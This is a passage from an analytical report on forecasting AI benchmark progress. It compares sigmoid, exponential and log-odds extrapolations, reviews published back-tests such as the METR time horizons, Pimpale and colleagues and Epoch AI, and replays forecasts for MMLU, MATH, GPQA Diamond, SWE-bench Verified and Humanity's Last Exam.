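The curves never differ by more than 0.4 percentage points through year 3, but they are 27 points apart by year 6. On a 500-question benchmark, a score of 22% has a standard error of 1.9 points. The forecaster would need at least 10,000 questions to tell the curves apart using only the first four scores.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain the problem with the equation behind the logistic curve:

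growth rate = k × y × (1 − y/L)

Here y is the current level, L is the plateau and k is the initial growth rate. When y is small compared with L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. We can therefore estimate k well from early data, but L almost not at all. In the table's year 0, the term is 0.97 for the higher plateau and 0.95 for the lower one, and a slightly larger k for the lower plateau can offset this difference.

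Sandberg and colleagues simulated a curve with a plateau of 1 and took five noisy measurements before the inflection, the point where growth starts to slow. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate of the plateau was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. These averages make the method look more accurate than it is, because the fit assumed beforehand that every plateau between 0 and 2 was equally likely, and the middle of that range is the true value. The noise was also larger than the curve's true values at the first three points, so the measurements were unlikely to move the estimate far. They warn that any single estimate is far less certain than the average.

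In another test, they simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as new cases came in. The estimated inflection point kept moving later with the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. Early estimates of the plateau also tend towards twice the current level. A forecaster who relies on such a fit will repeatedly conclude that growth is about to slow.

More precise data would not always help. Some S-shaped curves are exactly exponential until they reach half their plateau, so even perfect measurements up to that point are consistent with any higher plateau. A logistic fit would still give a specific plateau, but its value would come from the assumed shape of the curve. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 forecast that COVID-19 infections worldwide would total 14.12 million. When they wrote in September 2021, the count was already at least ten times as high.

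Sandberg and colleagues mainly recommend using outside knowledge to estimate the plateau. For benchmark scores, audits of the questions often provide such an estimate, and the forecaster should then set the ceiling at that value instead of fitting it. Without an outside estimate, they suggest treating an early plateau estimate as a lower bound, provided that growth does not start to slow sharply while the level is still low. They also describe a method by the forecaster Theodore Modis, who makes several fits with different weights on the data and keeps the one with the highest plateau.

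### A plateau fitted to METR's time horizons

Time horizons have no known maximum that could set the plateau of a sigmoid curve. METR rejects sigmoid fits to them because it has seen no slowdown, and says that without one, small differences in the data could give "wildly different asymptotes", or plateaus.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published in February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, already in the past. The mean squared error was 27 for their sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential curve, equivalent to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

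METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so its method penalises proportional errors. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, so the longest horizons have most of the influence on the fit. GPT-4 has a horizon of about 4 minutes. A curve that puts it at 8 is wrong by a factor of two, but the squared error is only 16. Putting GPT-5 at 147 minutes instead of 137 is a 7% error, with a squared error of 100. If the errors were squared in logarithms instead, the GPT-4 error would count almost 100 times as much as the GPT-5 error.

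The early models therefore had almost no effect on the sigmoid fit, although their steady doubling is the main evidence for exponential growth. The sigmoid also had three adjustable parameters, compared with two for METR's curve, and the test used the same 15 models as the fit. Fitting the logarithm of the horizon suits these data better because METR's uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon. Recent models contain the most information about a bend, which is the argument for giving them extra weight, but their horizons are also the most uncertain in minutes.

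The paper's other results confirm that the error measure matters more than the shape of the curve. Ge and colleagues built a model that multiplies an AI system's basic ability by a term for reasoning. The version in which both parts grow exponentially can reproduce METR's curve almost exactly by making the reasoning term negligible, yet its mean squared error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's curve. They had fitted it to successes and failures on individual tasks, not to minutes, so squared error in minutes was a poor test of it.

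Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They say comparing their two-part model with METR's curve is "not rigorous", because their model has more parameters, and that comparing fits with different error measures is "not fair". They wanted to show that a plateau was plausible and exponential forecasts were fragile, but accepted that exponential growth might continue.

### What later models showed

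The paper does not give the height of the plateau, but a logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons for models released around the inflection. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 92 minutes, and Grok 4, from July, had 110. If the curve passed between them, its plateau was between about 3.1 and 3.7 hours.

METR had published a higher figure before the paper appeared. It added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, and AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the model's horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes. That estimate predates the larger task suite, so the change of tasks cannot explain the difference. Alone, the estimate was weak evidence against the plateau, because METR's intervals often extend a factor of two above and below the estimate.

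Claude Opus 4.6 is much stronger evidence. METR added it eleven days after the date on the paper, and its corrected estimate is 11 hours 59 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and explains that it is so wide because models have nearly saturated METR's tasks. Even the lower end is above the plateau. METR's note also tests how far other reasonable choices would reduce the estimate:

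| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's estimate | 12.0 hours |
| Correction for noisy human times, central estimate | 8.4 hours |
| Other success curves, largest reduction | 7.8 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Correction for noisy human times, largest reduction METR considers possible | 4.8 hours |
| Plateau implied by the sigmoid | 3.1 to 3.7 hours |

No single change lowers the horizon to the plateau. Combining the last correction with the private tasks would lower it to about 2.9 hours, but that requires two unfavourable assumptions.

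In May 2026, METR warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it published an update with longer tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour work week is at least ten times the plateau.

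Most human times in the new suite are estimates, so the exact multiple is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3. Dividing 40 hours by 2.3 still gives 17 hours, far above the plateau.

These results refute the fitted sigmoid and its inflection in June 2025. The two-part model probably fails too. It put the inflection for reasoning in June 2026, so reasoning could at most roughly double the horizon after that. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5, it would have been about 6 hours by then, so the model would limit the horizon to about 12 hours plus any remaining growth in basic ability.

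The results do not show that the old exponential trend was right. Cotra calculated in January 2026 that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, about half the November figure. The results also give little information about work that is hard to check automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

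A later plateau also remains possible. Suppose horizons are now 40 hours and follow a logistic curve that levels off at 400 hours. The growth rate would be only 10% lower than at the start of the curve, making the doubling time 3.6 months instead of about 3.2. ErnestScribbler found that analysis choices alone can change the doubling time by nearly that much. Yet the curve's inflection point would be only about ten months away.

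## What published back-tests found

A curve can fit past scores closely and still forecast badly, as happened when Ge and colleagues fitted a curve with a plateau to time horizons. In a back-test, researchers fit a method only to data up to a past date and compare its forecasts with later results.

### Expanding windows and the no-change forecast

One forecast can be right by luck, so researchers usually repeat the test with an expanding window. They fit the method to the earliest scores, forecast the next ones, add the actual scores to the data and fit again. The table shows this for an invented benchmark with yearly frontier scores of 10%, 20%, 38%, 58% and 75%, using a straight line in log-odds.

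| Years used for the fit | Year forecast | Log-odds forecast | No-change forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 3 | 36% | 20% | 38% |
| 1–3 | 4 | 59% | 38% | 58% |
| 1–4 | 5 | 76% | 58% | 75% |

The no-change forecast repeats the latest known score. Its typical error (RMSE) here is about 18 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the line. Without this baseline, an error in points is hard to judge. An error of 3 points is very good when the score rises by 18, but when a nearly saturated benchmark rises by 1 point, assuming no change would have been more accurate.

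Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested no-change forecasts on a related problem. They used 12 sets of dated questions to forecast each of 19 open models' accuracy on newer questions from its accuracy on older ones. Repeating the latest year's accuracy gave an average error about a third smaller than using the average of all earlier years. With monthly data, the error was about a fifth smaller, and every trend method tested, including linear extrapolation, did better still.

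Only the questions changed in this study, not the models, so the results don't show how fast the frontier rises. Thomas and colleagues also forecast raw accuracy directly and did not compare it with log-odds. A no-change forecast is probably harder to beat in their setting, because a fixed model's accuracy can drift in either direction, while a frontier score can only stay the same or rise.

### Predicting across a tenfold increase in compute

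Epoch AI's 2023 study tested how well sigmoid curves predict benchmark scores from scaled compute. The researchers held out the models with the most scaled compute, fitted a curve to the others and predicted the held-out scores. For overall scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU, the predictions missed by an average of 6 percentage points across a tenfold increase in compute, and the error grew with larger increases.

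How good a 6-point error is depends on the starting score. With the slope from the earlier 40-to-60 example, a tenfold increase in compute raises a score from 60% to 84%, so a no-change forecast would miss by 24 points. The same increase raises a score of 95% to only 98.5%, so a no-change forecast would miss by 3.5 points and be more accurate than a forecast with a 6-point error.

Scores on single tasks were much harder to predict than overall scores. Epoch AI predicted more than half of BIG-Bench's tasks with an error below 10%, but some errors were far larger, especially on multiple-choice tasks. That fits the later finding by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues that multiple-choice scores depend on the probability a model assigns to the wrong options. The sigmoids still did significantly better on single tasks than a baseline that used each task's average score.

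The test orders models by compute, not by date, so a hidden model can be older than some of the models used for the fit. The 6-point error therefore does not measure the accuracy of forecasts made a year or two ahead. The error also leaves out uncertainty about how fast compute will grow.

This study comes closest to comparing vertical scales. Ho and colleagues report that it used a clipped line as well as a sigmoid, and a clipped line in the logarithm of compute extrapolates raw accuracy. But Epoch AI's summary gives the 6-point figure only for the sigmoid.

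### Date, compute or a capability score

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues back-tested each method on 38 open models and six benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), BBH (hard BIG-Bench tasks), the hardest MATH problems, GPQA, MuSR (multi-step reasoning) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, then tested each method on the second, third and fourth groups in turn, each time fitting it to all the earlier groups.

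Two of the six methods fit a sigmoid directly to the release date or to the logarithm of scaled compute. The other four extrapolate a capability score linearly, then convert it into a benchmark score with a sigmoid. One capability score is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. The other, PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for most of the differences between models.

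The table gives the RMSE for frontier models.

| Route to the benchmark score | From release date | From compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 pp | 11.9 pp |
| Through Elo | 9.5 pp | 19.7 pp |
| Through PC-1 | 8.2 pp | 10.5 pp |

Forecasts that started from the date had less error when they used a capability score as an intermediate step. This may be because Pimpale and colleagues fitted the second curve to all the models instead of just the few at the frontier. When used directly, date and compute predicted about equally well.

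A separate test of the second curve used the capability scores that the later models actually achieved. The error over all models was 6.8 points with PC-1 and 8.0 with Elo. These figures measure only the conversion from capability score to benchmark score, so a real forecast, which must also predict the capability score, will usually have a larger error.

These comparisons use very few data points. On MMLU-Pro, only nine of the 38 models set a record when they came out, and only four of those came after the first group. Some test periods were just two months long. One badly fitted line could explain the 19.7-point error in predicting scores from compute via Elo.

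Pimpale and colleagues did not include a no-change forecast, but they published the scores and dates needed to make a rough one. Repeating the last record in each window gives an error of about 6.5 points if we average the RMSEs of the test groups, and about 9 points if we average the squared errors before taking the root. Neither number is precise, because the published figures are rounded and the exact group boundaries are uncertain. Still, they suggest that the best of the six methods did not clearly improve on a no-change forecast.

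Most records in the data rose by only a few points at a time, which favours the no-change forecast. It missed by the most when Llama 3 70B raised the record from 60% to 81% on IFEval and from 7% to 25% on MATH, and when Qwen2 72B then reached 38% on MATH. Over a longer period, with more such jumps, a no-change forecast should be less accurate than the other forecasts.

The test compares horizontal axes and the routes from them to a benchmark score, not vertical scales. All six methods end in a sigmoid, so none extrapolates raw accuracy. The sigmoids also have a floor of zero, although random guessing among GPQA's four options would average 25%.

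### How the forecasts for January 2026 turned out

Pimpale and colleagues then used the route from date through Elo to forecast three agent benchmarks about a year ahead. For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, they made one forecast for a simple set-up ("low elicitation") and another for the best public set-ups ("high elicitation"). For RE-Bench, they had only results from METR, which had made little effort to improve performance.

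| Benchmark and set-up | Best earlier score | Forecast for January 2026 | Outcome | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple | 34% | 54% | 76.8% | 23 pp too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, best | 72% | 87% | 80.9% | 6 pp too high |
| Cybench, best | 35% | 66% | 82% | 16 pp too low |
| RE-Bench | 0.51 | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low |

The first outcome is Claude Opus 4.5's score on a leaderboard that gives every model only a command line and a basic loop, reported in gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026). The leaderboard is from February, but the model was already available in January. The other three outcomes come from Epoch AI's review of the 2025 forecasting survey. All four forecasts were closer to the outcome than a no-change forecast, which would have missed by 43, 9 and 47 points, and by 0.62 on RE-Bench.

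The forecast for Cybench with a simple set-up was 55%. TakeOverBench, a site that tracks dangerous capabilities, lists 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025. The forecast counts as a success only if that result came from an equally simple set-up and no better model appeared by January.

On SWE-bench Verified, the same method gave a forecast that was too low for the simple set-up and too high for the best one. It predicted a gap of 33 points between them, but the actual gap was 4. When Pimpale and colleagues collected their data, the best public software nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. Newer models apparently benefited much less from such software. Changing the vertical scale would not have corrected both errors, because a scale that raised the low forecast would probably have raised the high one too.

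A rough calculation also suggests that the scale explains little of the 23-point miss. In the paper's data, the record score with the simple set-up rose from 17.1% in November 2023 to 34.2% in December 2024. Extending a straight line through those two points to January 2026 gives 50% in raw accuracy and 55% in log-odds. To reach 76.8%, the log-odds had to rise slightly more than twice as fast as before.

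Reasoning models are the likely reason the forecast was too low. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they did not account for models that use more inference compute on each problem, and the 76.8% run used Opus 4.5's high reasoning setting. Differences between set-ups that both count as simple may also matter. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that scores improved significantly when it upgraded its software, environments and token limits in February 2026.

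Other forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were also too high. The survey's median was 88%, and according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the scenario *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. Faulty questions probably don't explain why scores stayed near 81%. Epoch AI cites an error rate of 5% to 10%, and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the many models it had run.

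Models reached the forecast score about three months late. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* table lists 80.9% in November 2025 and 87.6% on 16 April 2026. The timing of model releases could easily explain a delay that short.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when models would reach 90%. They expected the best set-ups to do so around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027, and the simple set-up to do so in January 2028. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% with a simple set-up by 1 September 2026, at least 16 months before the forecast date for 90%. Memorised answers may have raised that score, but it would still be at least 90% without them unless they added more than 7 points.

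On Cybench, the survey respondents' forecasts were too low, as the sigmoid's was, with a median of 62%. Some had assumed that developers would avoid publishing high scores on a cybersecurity test. Progress was also uneven. Anthropic describes a striking improvement from Claude Opus 4.1 to Sonnet 4.5, released less than two months later. The page *Cybench*, which summarises Anthropic's results, lists a score of 89% for Opus 4.5 on 35 of the 40 challenges. Opus 4.5 would score between 78% and 90% on the full set, depending on the other five challenges, and that range includes the survey's 82%.

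The RE-Bench comparison is less exact, because the score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks. The survey's median of 1.1 was much closer to that score than the sigmoid's 0.73. Pimpale and colleagues expected a model to match the human expert baseline of 1 around December 2026, which was about a year too late. Their 95% interval, from August 2025 to May 2033, included the outcome, but at nearly eight years it is too wide to help much with planning.

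### Straight and accelerating capability trends

If progress speeds up or slows down, a forecaster may need a different time trend. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight trends on four capability scales: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

Three of the eight trends used straight lines: a single line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a line that can change slope at a breakpoint. The other five were curves that steepen over time. The mildest was a curve whose slope grows with the logarithm of time, and the most extreme was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

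Epoch AI started with at least four or five data points and added one at a time. It measured forecast errors at several horizons of up to 12 months, and chose six months as the main horizon before seeing the results. It also repeated the test with different ways of selecting models and weighting the days between releases, and checked whether leaving out a few data points changed the ranking.

Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall on the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several of the steepening curves also did well on individual scales, so the test doesn't settle how fast progress will be.

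A single line did best on WeirdML V2. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused on training for these conditions. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the speed of progress hard to detect.

Before OpenAI released o1 in late 2024, nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models, and few would have known that the distinction between them and other models would matter. Epoch AI chose the eight candidate trends after seeing the change, so the winning trend benefited from hindsight. The result is good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence that a forecaster would have chosen the right trend in advance.

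In a simpler test, Ho and colleagues fitted a single line to the frontier's capability scores up to September 2024. The line slightly underestimated the following year's scores. They had deliberately chosen a difficult cutoff, just before reasoning models arrived, and every later model that advanced the frontier was a reasoning model.

A small error in forecasting capability can throw a benchmark forecast off by many percentage points. An error of 0.1 on Ho and colleagues' scale is about 2.4 ECI points. On a benchmark whose log-odds rise by 0.30 per ECI point, underestimating capability by that much would mean forecasting 50% for a model that actually scores 67%.

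Neither test compares log-odds with raw accuracy. All four capability scales assume a sigmoid, so the tests only show which trend to use once a forecaster has chosen log-odds.

### Wrong scale or wrong rate?

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts by experts, professional forecasters, the public and Todd, most of which were too low. It gives two reasons why Todd's own early forecasts missed. One is that it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so many of the forecasts fell halfway between the old and new rates. The other is that Todd misjudged the scale. On a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%.

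In log-odds, the rise from 2% to 4% (0.71 units) is closer to the rise from 10% to 20% (0.81) than to the rise from 10% to 12% (0.20), which supports the second point. But this mistake makes little difference at first. If a score rose from 2% to 4% over the past year, extrapolating raw accuracy gives 6% a year from now and extrapolating log-odds gives 8%. Three years from now, the forecasts are 10% and 26%.

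Todd's two clearest misses emerged much faster than that. In August 2025, Todd forecast scores for the end of 2026 of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, and 32% on FrontierMath. By the end of 2025, the best scores had already reached 53% and 40%. The choice of scale is unlikely to explain gaps that opened within about four months, so faster progress is the better explanation.

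Todd's longer-range forecast for FrontierMath was 97% in 2030, but models had already reached 94% by September 2026. Part of this gap comes from a change to the benchmark. Faulty problems limited scores on the old version to about 57%, so the 94% almost certainly comes from the version that Epoch AI corrected in June.

| FrontierMath | Gain in log-odds | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's forecasts, end of 2026 to end of 2030 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
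| Actual scores, end of 2025 to September 2026, ceiling of 100% throughout | 3.2 | about 4.5 |
| The same scores, ceiling of 57% for the old version | 1.9 | about 2.7 |

Even after this correction for the change in the ceiling, progress was about two and a half times as fast as the forecasts implied. Without the correction, the ratio would have been more than four.

Cotra's forecast for METR's time horizon separates rate from scale more clearly, because it already used a reasonable scale, doublings, but assumed too low a rate. In January 2026, Cotra expected a 50% horizon of about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Cotra had set this forecast a little above the long-run trend in case the faster recent trend continued. The best horizon had reached about 40 hours by November, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

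Todd says that forecasts made after correcting both mistakes were more accurate. Since Todd corrected the mistakes at about the same time, the improvement doesn't show how much each one mattered. The forecasts were also personal judgements, not extrapolations from a fitted curve. Still, the misses by Todd, by Cotra and by Pimpale and colleagues' simple set-up all suggest that the rate is the larger problem over about a year.

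### The comparison that is missing

No published back-test appears to have extrapolated the same frontier scores over time in both raw accuracy and log-odds and compared the errors. Ho and colleagues compared a sigmoid with a clipped line, but they hid scores at random, so the fit could use scores from models released after the ones it predicted. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared more scales than anyone else, but only for filling in known models' missing benchmark scores.

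A direct test would apply both methods to the same scores, with the same floor and ceiling, and compare their forecasts for the same dates. It would also need a no-change forecast, enough time for the two curves to separate, and benchmarks at different stages. Over one year, the two scales would give nearly the same forecast for a benchmark near 50%. Testing only benchmarks near saturation would favour log-odds, because an unclipped line in raw accuracy soon passes 100%.

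## Replaying five benchmarks on each scale

Published scores are enough to run a small version of this missing test by hand. The calculation below is new to this report and covers MMLU, MATH, GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam. Each forecast over time uses only two past scores, so a reader can check it with a calculator.

### The score histories

A score counts from the month the model's developer announced it, even if the model came out later. Scores that models got using outside tools, such as web search or a code interpreter, don't count, except on SWE-bench Verified, where every model needs an agent program to edit code. Scores based on a majority vote over several answers count, except on GPQA Diamond.

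| Benchmark | Record scores |
|---|---|
| MMLU | Sep 2020: 48.9% (UnifiedQA); Dec 2021: 60.0% (Gopher); Mar 2022: 67.5% (Chinchilla); Mar 2023: 86.4% (GPT-4); Dec 2023: 90.0% (Gemini Ultra); Sep 2024: 92.3% (o1-preview) |
| MATH | Mar 2021: 6.9% (GPT-2); Jun 2022: 50.3% (Minerva); May 2023: 69.6% (fine-tuned GPT-4); Apr 2024: 72.2% (GPT-4 Turbo); Sep 2024: 94.8% (o1); Jan 2025: 97.9% (o3-mini); Apr 2025: 98.2% (o4-mini) |
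| GPQA Diamond | Nov 2023: 39% (GPT-4); Mar 2024: 50.4% (Claude 3 Opus); Jun 2024: 59.4% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet); Sep 2024: 77.3% (o1); Dec 2024: 87.7% (o3); Aug 2025: 88.4% (GPT-5 Pro); Dec 2025: 93.2% (GPT-5.2 Pro); Mar 2026: 94.4% (GPT-5.4 Pro); Oct 2026: 96.4% (Gemini 4) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Aug 2024: 33.2% (GPT-4o); Dec 2024: 55.0%, then 71.7% (o3); mid-2025: 74.5% (Claude Opus 4.1); Nov 2025: 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5); Apr 2026: 87.6% (Claude Opus 4.7); Jun 2026: 95.0% (Claude Fable 5); by Sep 2026: 97.0% (Claude Opus 5) |
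| Humanity's Last Exam | Jan 2025: 8.3% (o1); Jun 2025: 21.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro); Aug 2025: 25.3% (GPT-5); Nov 2025: 38.3% (Gemini 3 Pro); Feb 2026: 48.4% (Gemini 3 Deep Think); Sep 2026: 61.4% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The first MMLU score comes from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), and the first MATH score from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021). Minerva's score is from *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), and the 69.6% is from *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives the September 2024 scores on all three tests. GPT-4 Turbo's MATH score is from a copy of OpenAI's results table on Ecosyste.ms, and the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini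 and o4-mini are from *OpenAI Simple Evals*.

The site There's An AI For That gives the dates of the GPQA Diamond records from December 2025 to March 2026, and LLM Reference lists the latest record. The first SWE-bench Verified score comes from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the two December 2024 scores from Epoch AI, and the last two from Vals AI. For Humanity's Last Exam, Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* gives the first score and the 48.4%, a March 2026 article titled *Humanity's Last Exam* gives the three scores between them, and Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* gives the latest. The remaining figures come from developers' launch reports, the paper that introduced GPQA, and the sources of the earlier forecast reviews.

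### The rules of the test

Each forecast starts in the month when the normalised score first reached 20%, 50% or 80%. Scores on MMLU and SWE-bench Verified were already above 20% at release, and the MATH score passed 20% and 50% at once with Minerva. On Humanity's Last Exam, raw scores of 21.6% and 48.4% count as the 20% and 50% starts, although they normalise to 18% and 46%. This gives eleven starts in total.

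For each start date, the replay draws a straight line through the benchmark's first score and its record score as of that date, then extends the line by 6 and 12 months. It does this on three scales: raw accuracy, log-odds, and log-odds of the normalised score. Forecasts above 100% are capped at 100%.

The floor is 25% for MMLU and GPQA Diamond and 0% for MATH and SWE-bench Verified. It is 4% for Humanity's Last Exam, assuming that a fifth of its questions offer five options. The ceiling is 92.5% for the November 2025 forecast on SWE-bench Verified and 100% for every other forecast. The 92.5% figure is the middle of the range that Epoch AI's error estimate implies. Audits of the other benchmarks came too late to use or covered only some of the questions.

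### One forecast in full

GPQA Diamond's first score was 39% in November 2023. By March 2024, four months later, the record was 50.4%. The forecast for March 2025 works as follows:

1. In raw accuracy, the gain is 11.4 pp in four months, or 2.85 a month. Twelve more months add 34.2 pp, which gives 84.6%.
2. In log-odds, the scores are ln(39/61) = −0.447 and ln(50.4/49.6) = 0.016, a gain of 0.1158 a month. Twelve more months give 1.406, which is 80.3%.
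3. With the floor, they are ln(14/61) = −1.472 and ln(25.4/49.6) = −0.669, a gain of 0.2006 a month. Twelve more months give 1.738, which is 85.0% of the usable range, or a score of 25 + 75 × 0.850 = 88.8%.

The record in March 2025 was 87.7%. The raw-accuracy forecast was 3.1 pp too low, the log-odds forecast 7.4 pp too low and the normalised forecast 1.1 pp too high. A no-change forecast was 37.3 pp too low. Accounting for the floor raises the log-odds forecast because the models had covered only a third of the usable range and were approaching the steepest part of the curve.

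### The errors

The table gives each forecast minus the actual score, in percentage points. The first number in each cell is for 6 months ahead and the second for 12. For the last forecast on Humanity's Last Exam, the only comparison is 7 months ahead.

| Start and score | Actual | No change | Raw accuracy | Log-odds | Normalised log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From 20%** | | | | | |
| GPQA Diamond, Mar 2024, 50.4% | 77.3 / 87.7 | −26.9 / −37.3 | −9.8 / −3.1 | −10.2 / −7.4 | −5.0 / +1.1 |
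| Humanity's Last Exam, Jun 2025, 21.6% | 38.3 / 48.4 | −16.7 / −26.8 | −0.7 / +5.1 | +12.9 / +31.5 | +22.8 / +42.6 |
| **From 50%** | | | | | |
| MMLU, Mar 2022, 67.5% | 67.5 / 86.4 | 0 / −18.9 | +6.2 / −6.5 | +5.4 / −8.7 | +6.1 / −7.3 |
| MATH, Jun 2022, 50.3% | 50.3 / 69.6 | 0 / −19.3 | +17.4 / +15.4 | +23.9 / +19.5 | +23.9 / +19.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, Sep 2024, 77.3% | 87.7 / 88.4 | −10.4 / −11.1 | +12.3 / +11.6 | +2.6 / +7.8 | +4.9 / +9.6 |
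| SWE-bench Verified, Dec 2024, 71.7% | 74.5 / 80.9 | −2.8 / −9.2 | +25.5 / +19.1 | +22.2 / +18.8 | +22.2 / +18.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Feb 2026, 48.4% | 61.4 / – | −13.0 / – | +8.6 / – | +15.4 / – | +19.9 / – |
| **From 80%** | | | | | |
| MMLU, Mar 2023, 86.4% | 86.4 / 90.0 | 0 / −3.6 | +7.5 / +10.0 | +3.9 / +3.1 | +4.3 / +3.8 |
| MATH, Sep 2024, 94.8% | 97.9 / 98.2 | −3.1 / −3.4 | +2.1 / +1.8 | −0.3 / +0.7 | −0.3 / +0.7 |
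| GPQA Diamond, Dec 2024, 87.7% | 87.7 / 93.2 | 0 / −5.5 | +12.3 / +6.8 | +7.9 / +5.3 | +8.9 / +6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Nov 2025, 80.9% | 87.6 / 97.0 | −6.7 / −16.1 | +12.4 / +3.0 | +3.3 / −1.1 | +0.3 / −6.2 |

Averaging the sizes of these errors gives:

| Start | No change | Raw accuracy | Log-odds | Normalised log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22 / 32 pp | 5 / 4 pp | 12 / 19 pp | 14 / 22 pp |
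| 50% | 5 / 15 pp | 14 / 13 pp | 14 / 14 pp | 15 / 14 pp |
| 80% | 2 / 7 pp | 9 / 5 pp | 4 / 3 pp | 3 / 4 pp |

In forecasts starting from a score of 50%, the scales tied, as expected from the theory. In the eight forecasts starting from 80%, log-odds beat raw accuracy every time. This result is less impressive because seven of the eight raw-accuracy forecasts were essentially 100%, which few forecasters would have believed.

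When scores started low, log-odds did not forecast better than raw accuracy. On GPQA Diamond they helped only after normalisation, and on Humanity's Last Exam they were far too optimistic. For December 2025, the log-odds forecast for the exam was 51% and the raw-accuracy forecast was 37.6%, while the record was 38.3%. The paper "Humanity's Last Exam" had also said at launch that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of that year. For June 2026, the log-odds forecast was 80% and the raw-accuracy forecast was 54%. The actual score of 48.4% may be slightly out of date, but even September's 61.4% is much closer to the raw-accuracy forecast.

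The exam's first score probably explains much of this. The makers chose questions that existing models failed, which held the first scores down and made the later rise look steeper. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, below the assumed 4% floor for guessing. Normalising made the forecast worse because it stretched the difference between two scores near that floor. A floor calculated from the answer format is therefore unreliable when the makers chose questions that the tested models failed.

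The no-change forecast did best six months ahead from starting scores of both 50% and 80%. But every forecast starts in a month when a new model set a record, and in four of the eleven cases no higher score followed within six months. The no-change forecast would probably do worse if it started on an ordinary day.

### Ceilings near the top

With a 92.5% ceiling, the 6-month forecast for SWE-bench Verified, for May 2026, was almost exactly right. Models then passed that ceiling, and the 12-month forecast was 6 points too low. Plain log-odds was less accurate at 6 months but more accurate at 12. OpenAI's February 2026 audit implied a ceiling of 83.6%, which a model exceeded in April.

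A ceiling that is too low can also improve a forecast by slowing one that rises too fast. With a ceiling of 92%, the December 2024 forecast for GPQA Diamond would have had errors of +3.6 and −1.3 pp instead of +8.9 and +6.0 pp, even though the record had passed 92% by December 2025.

Human performance is a poor ceiling for a model's score unless the answer key prevents anyone from doing better. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" estimated expert-level accuracy on MMLU at 89.8%. Using that as the ceiling in March 2023 would have given a forecast of 88.9% for March 2024, only 1.1 points too low, but it would also have ruled out the 90.0% that Gemini Ultra had already reached by then.

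### The date of reaching 90%

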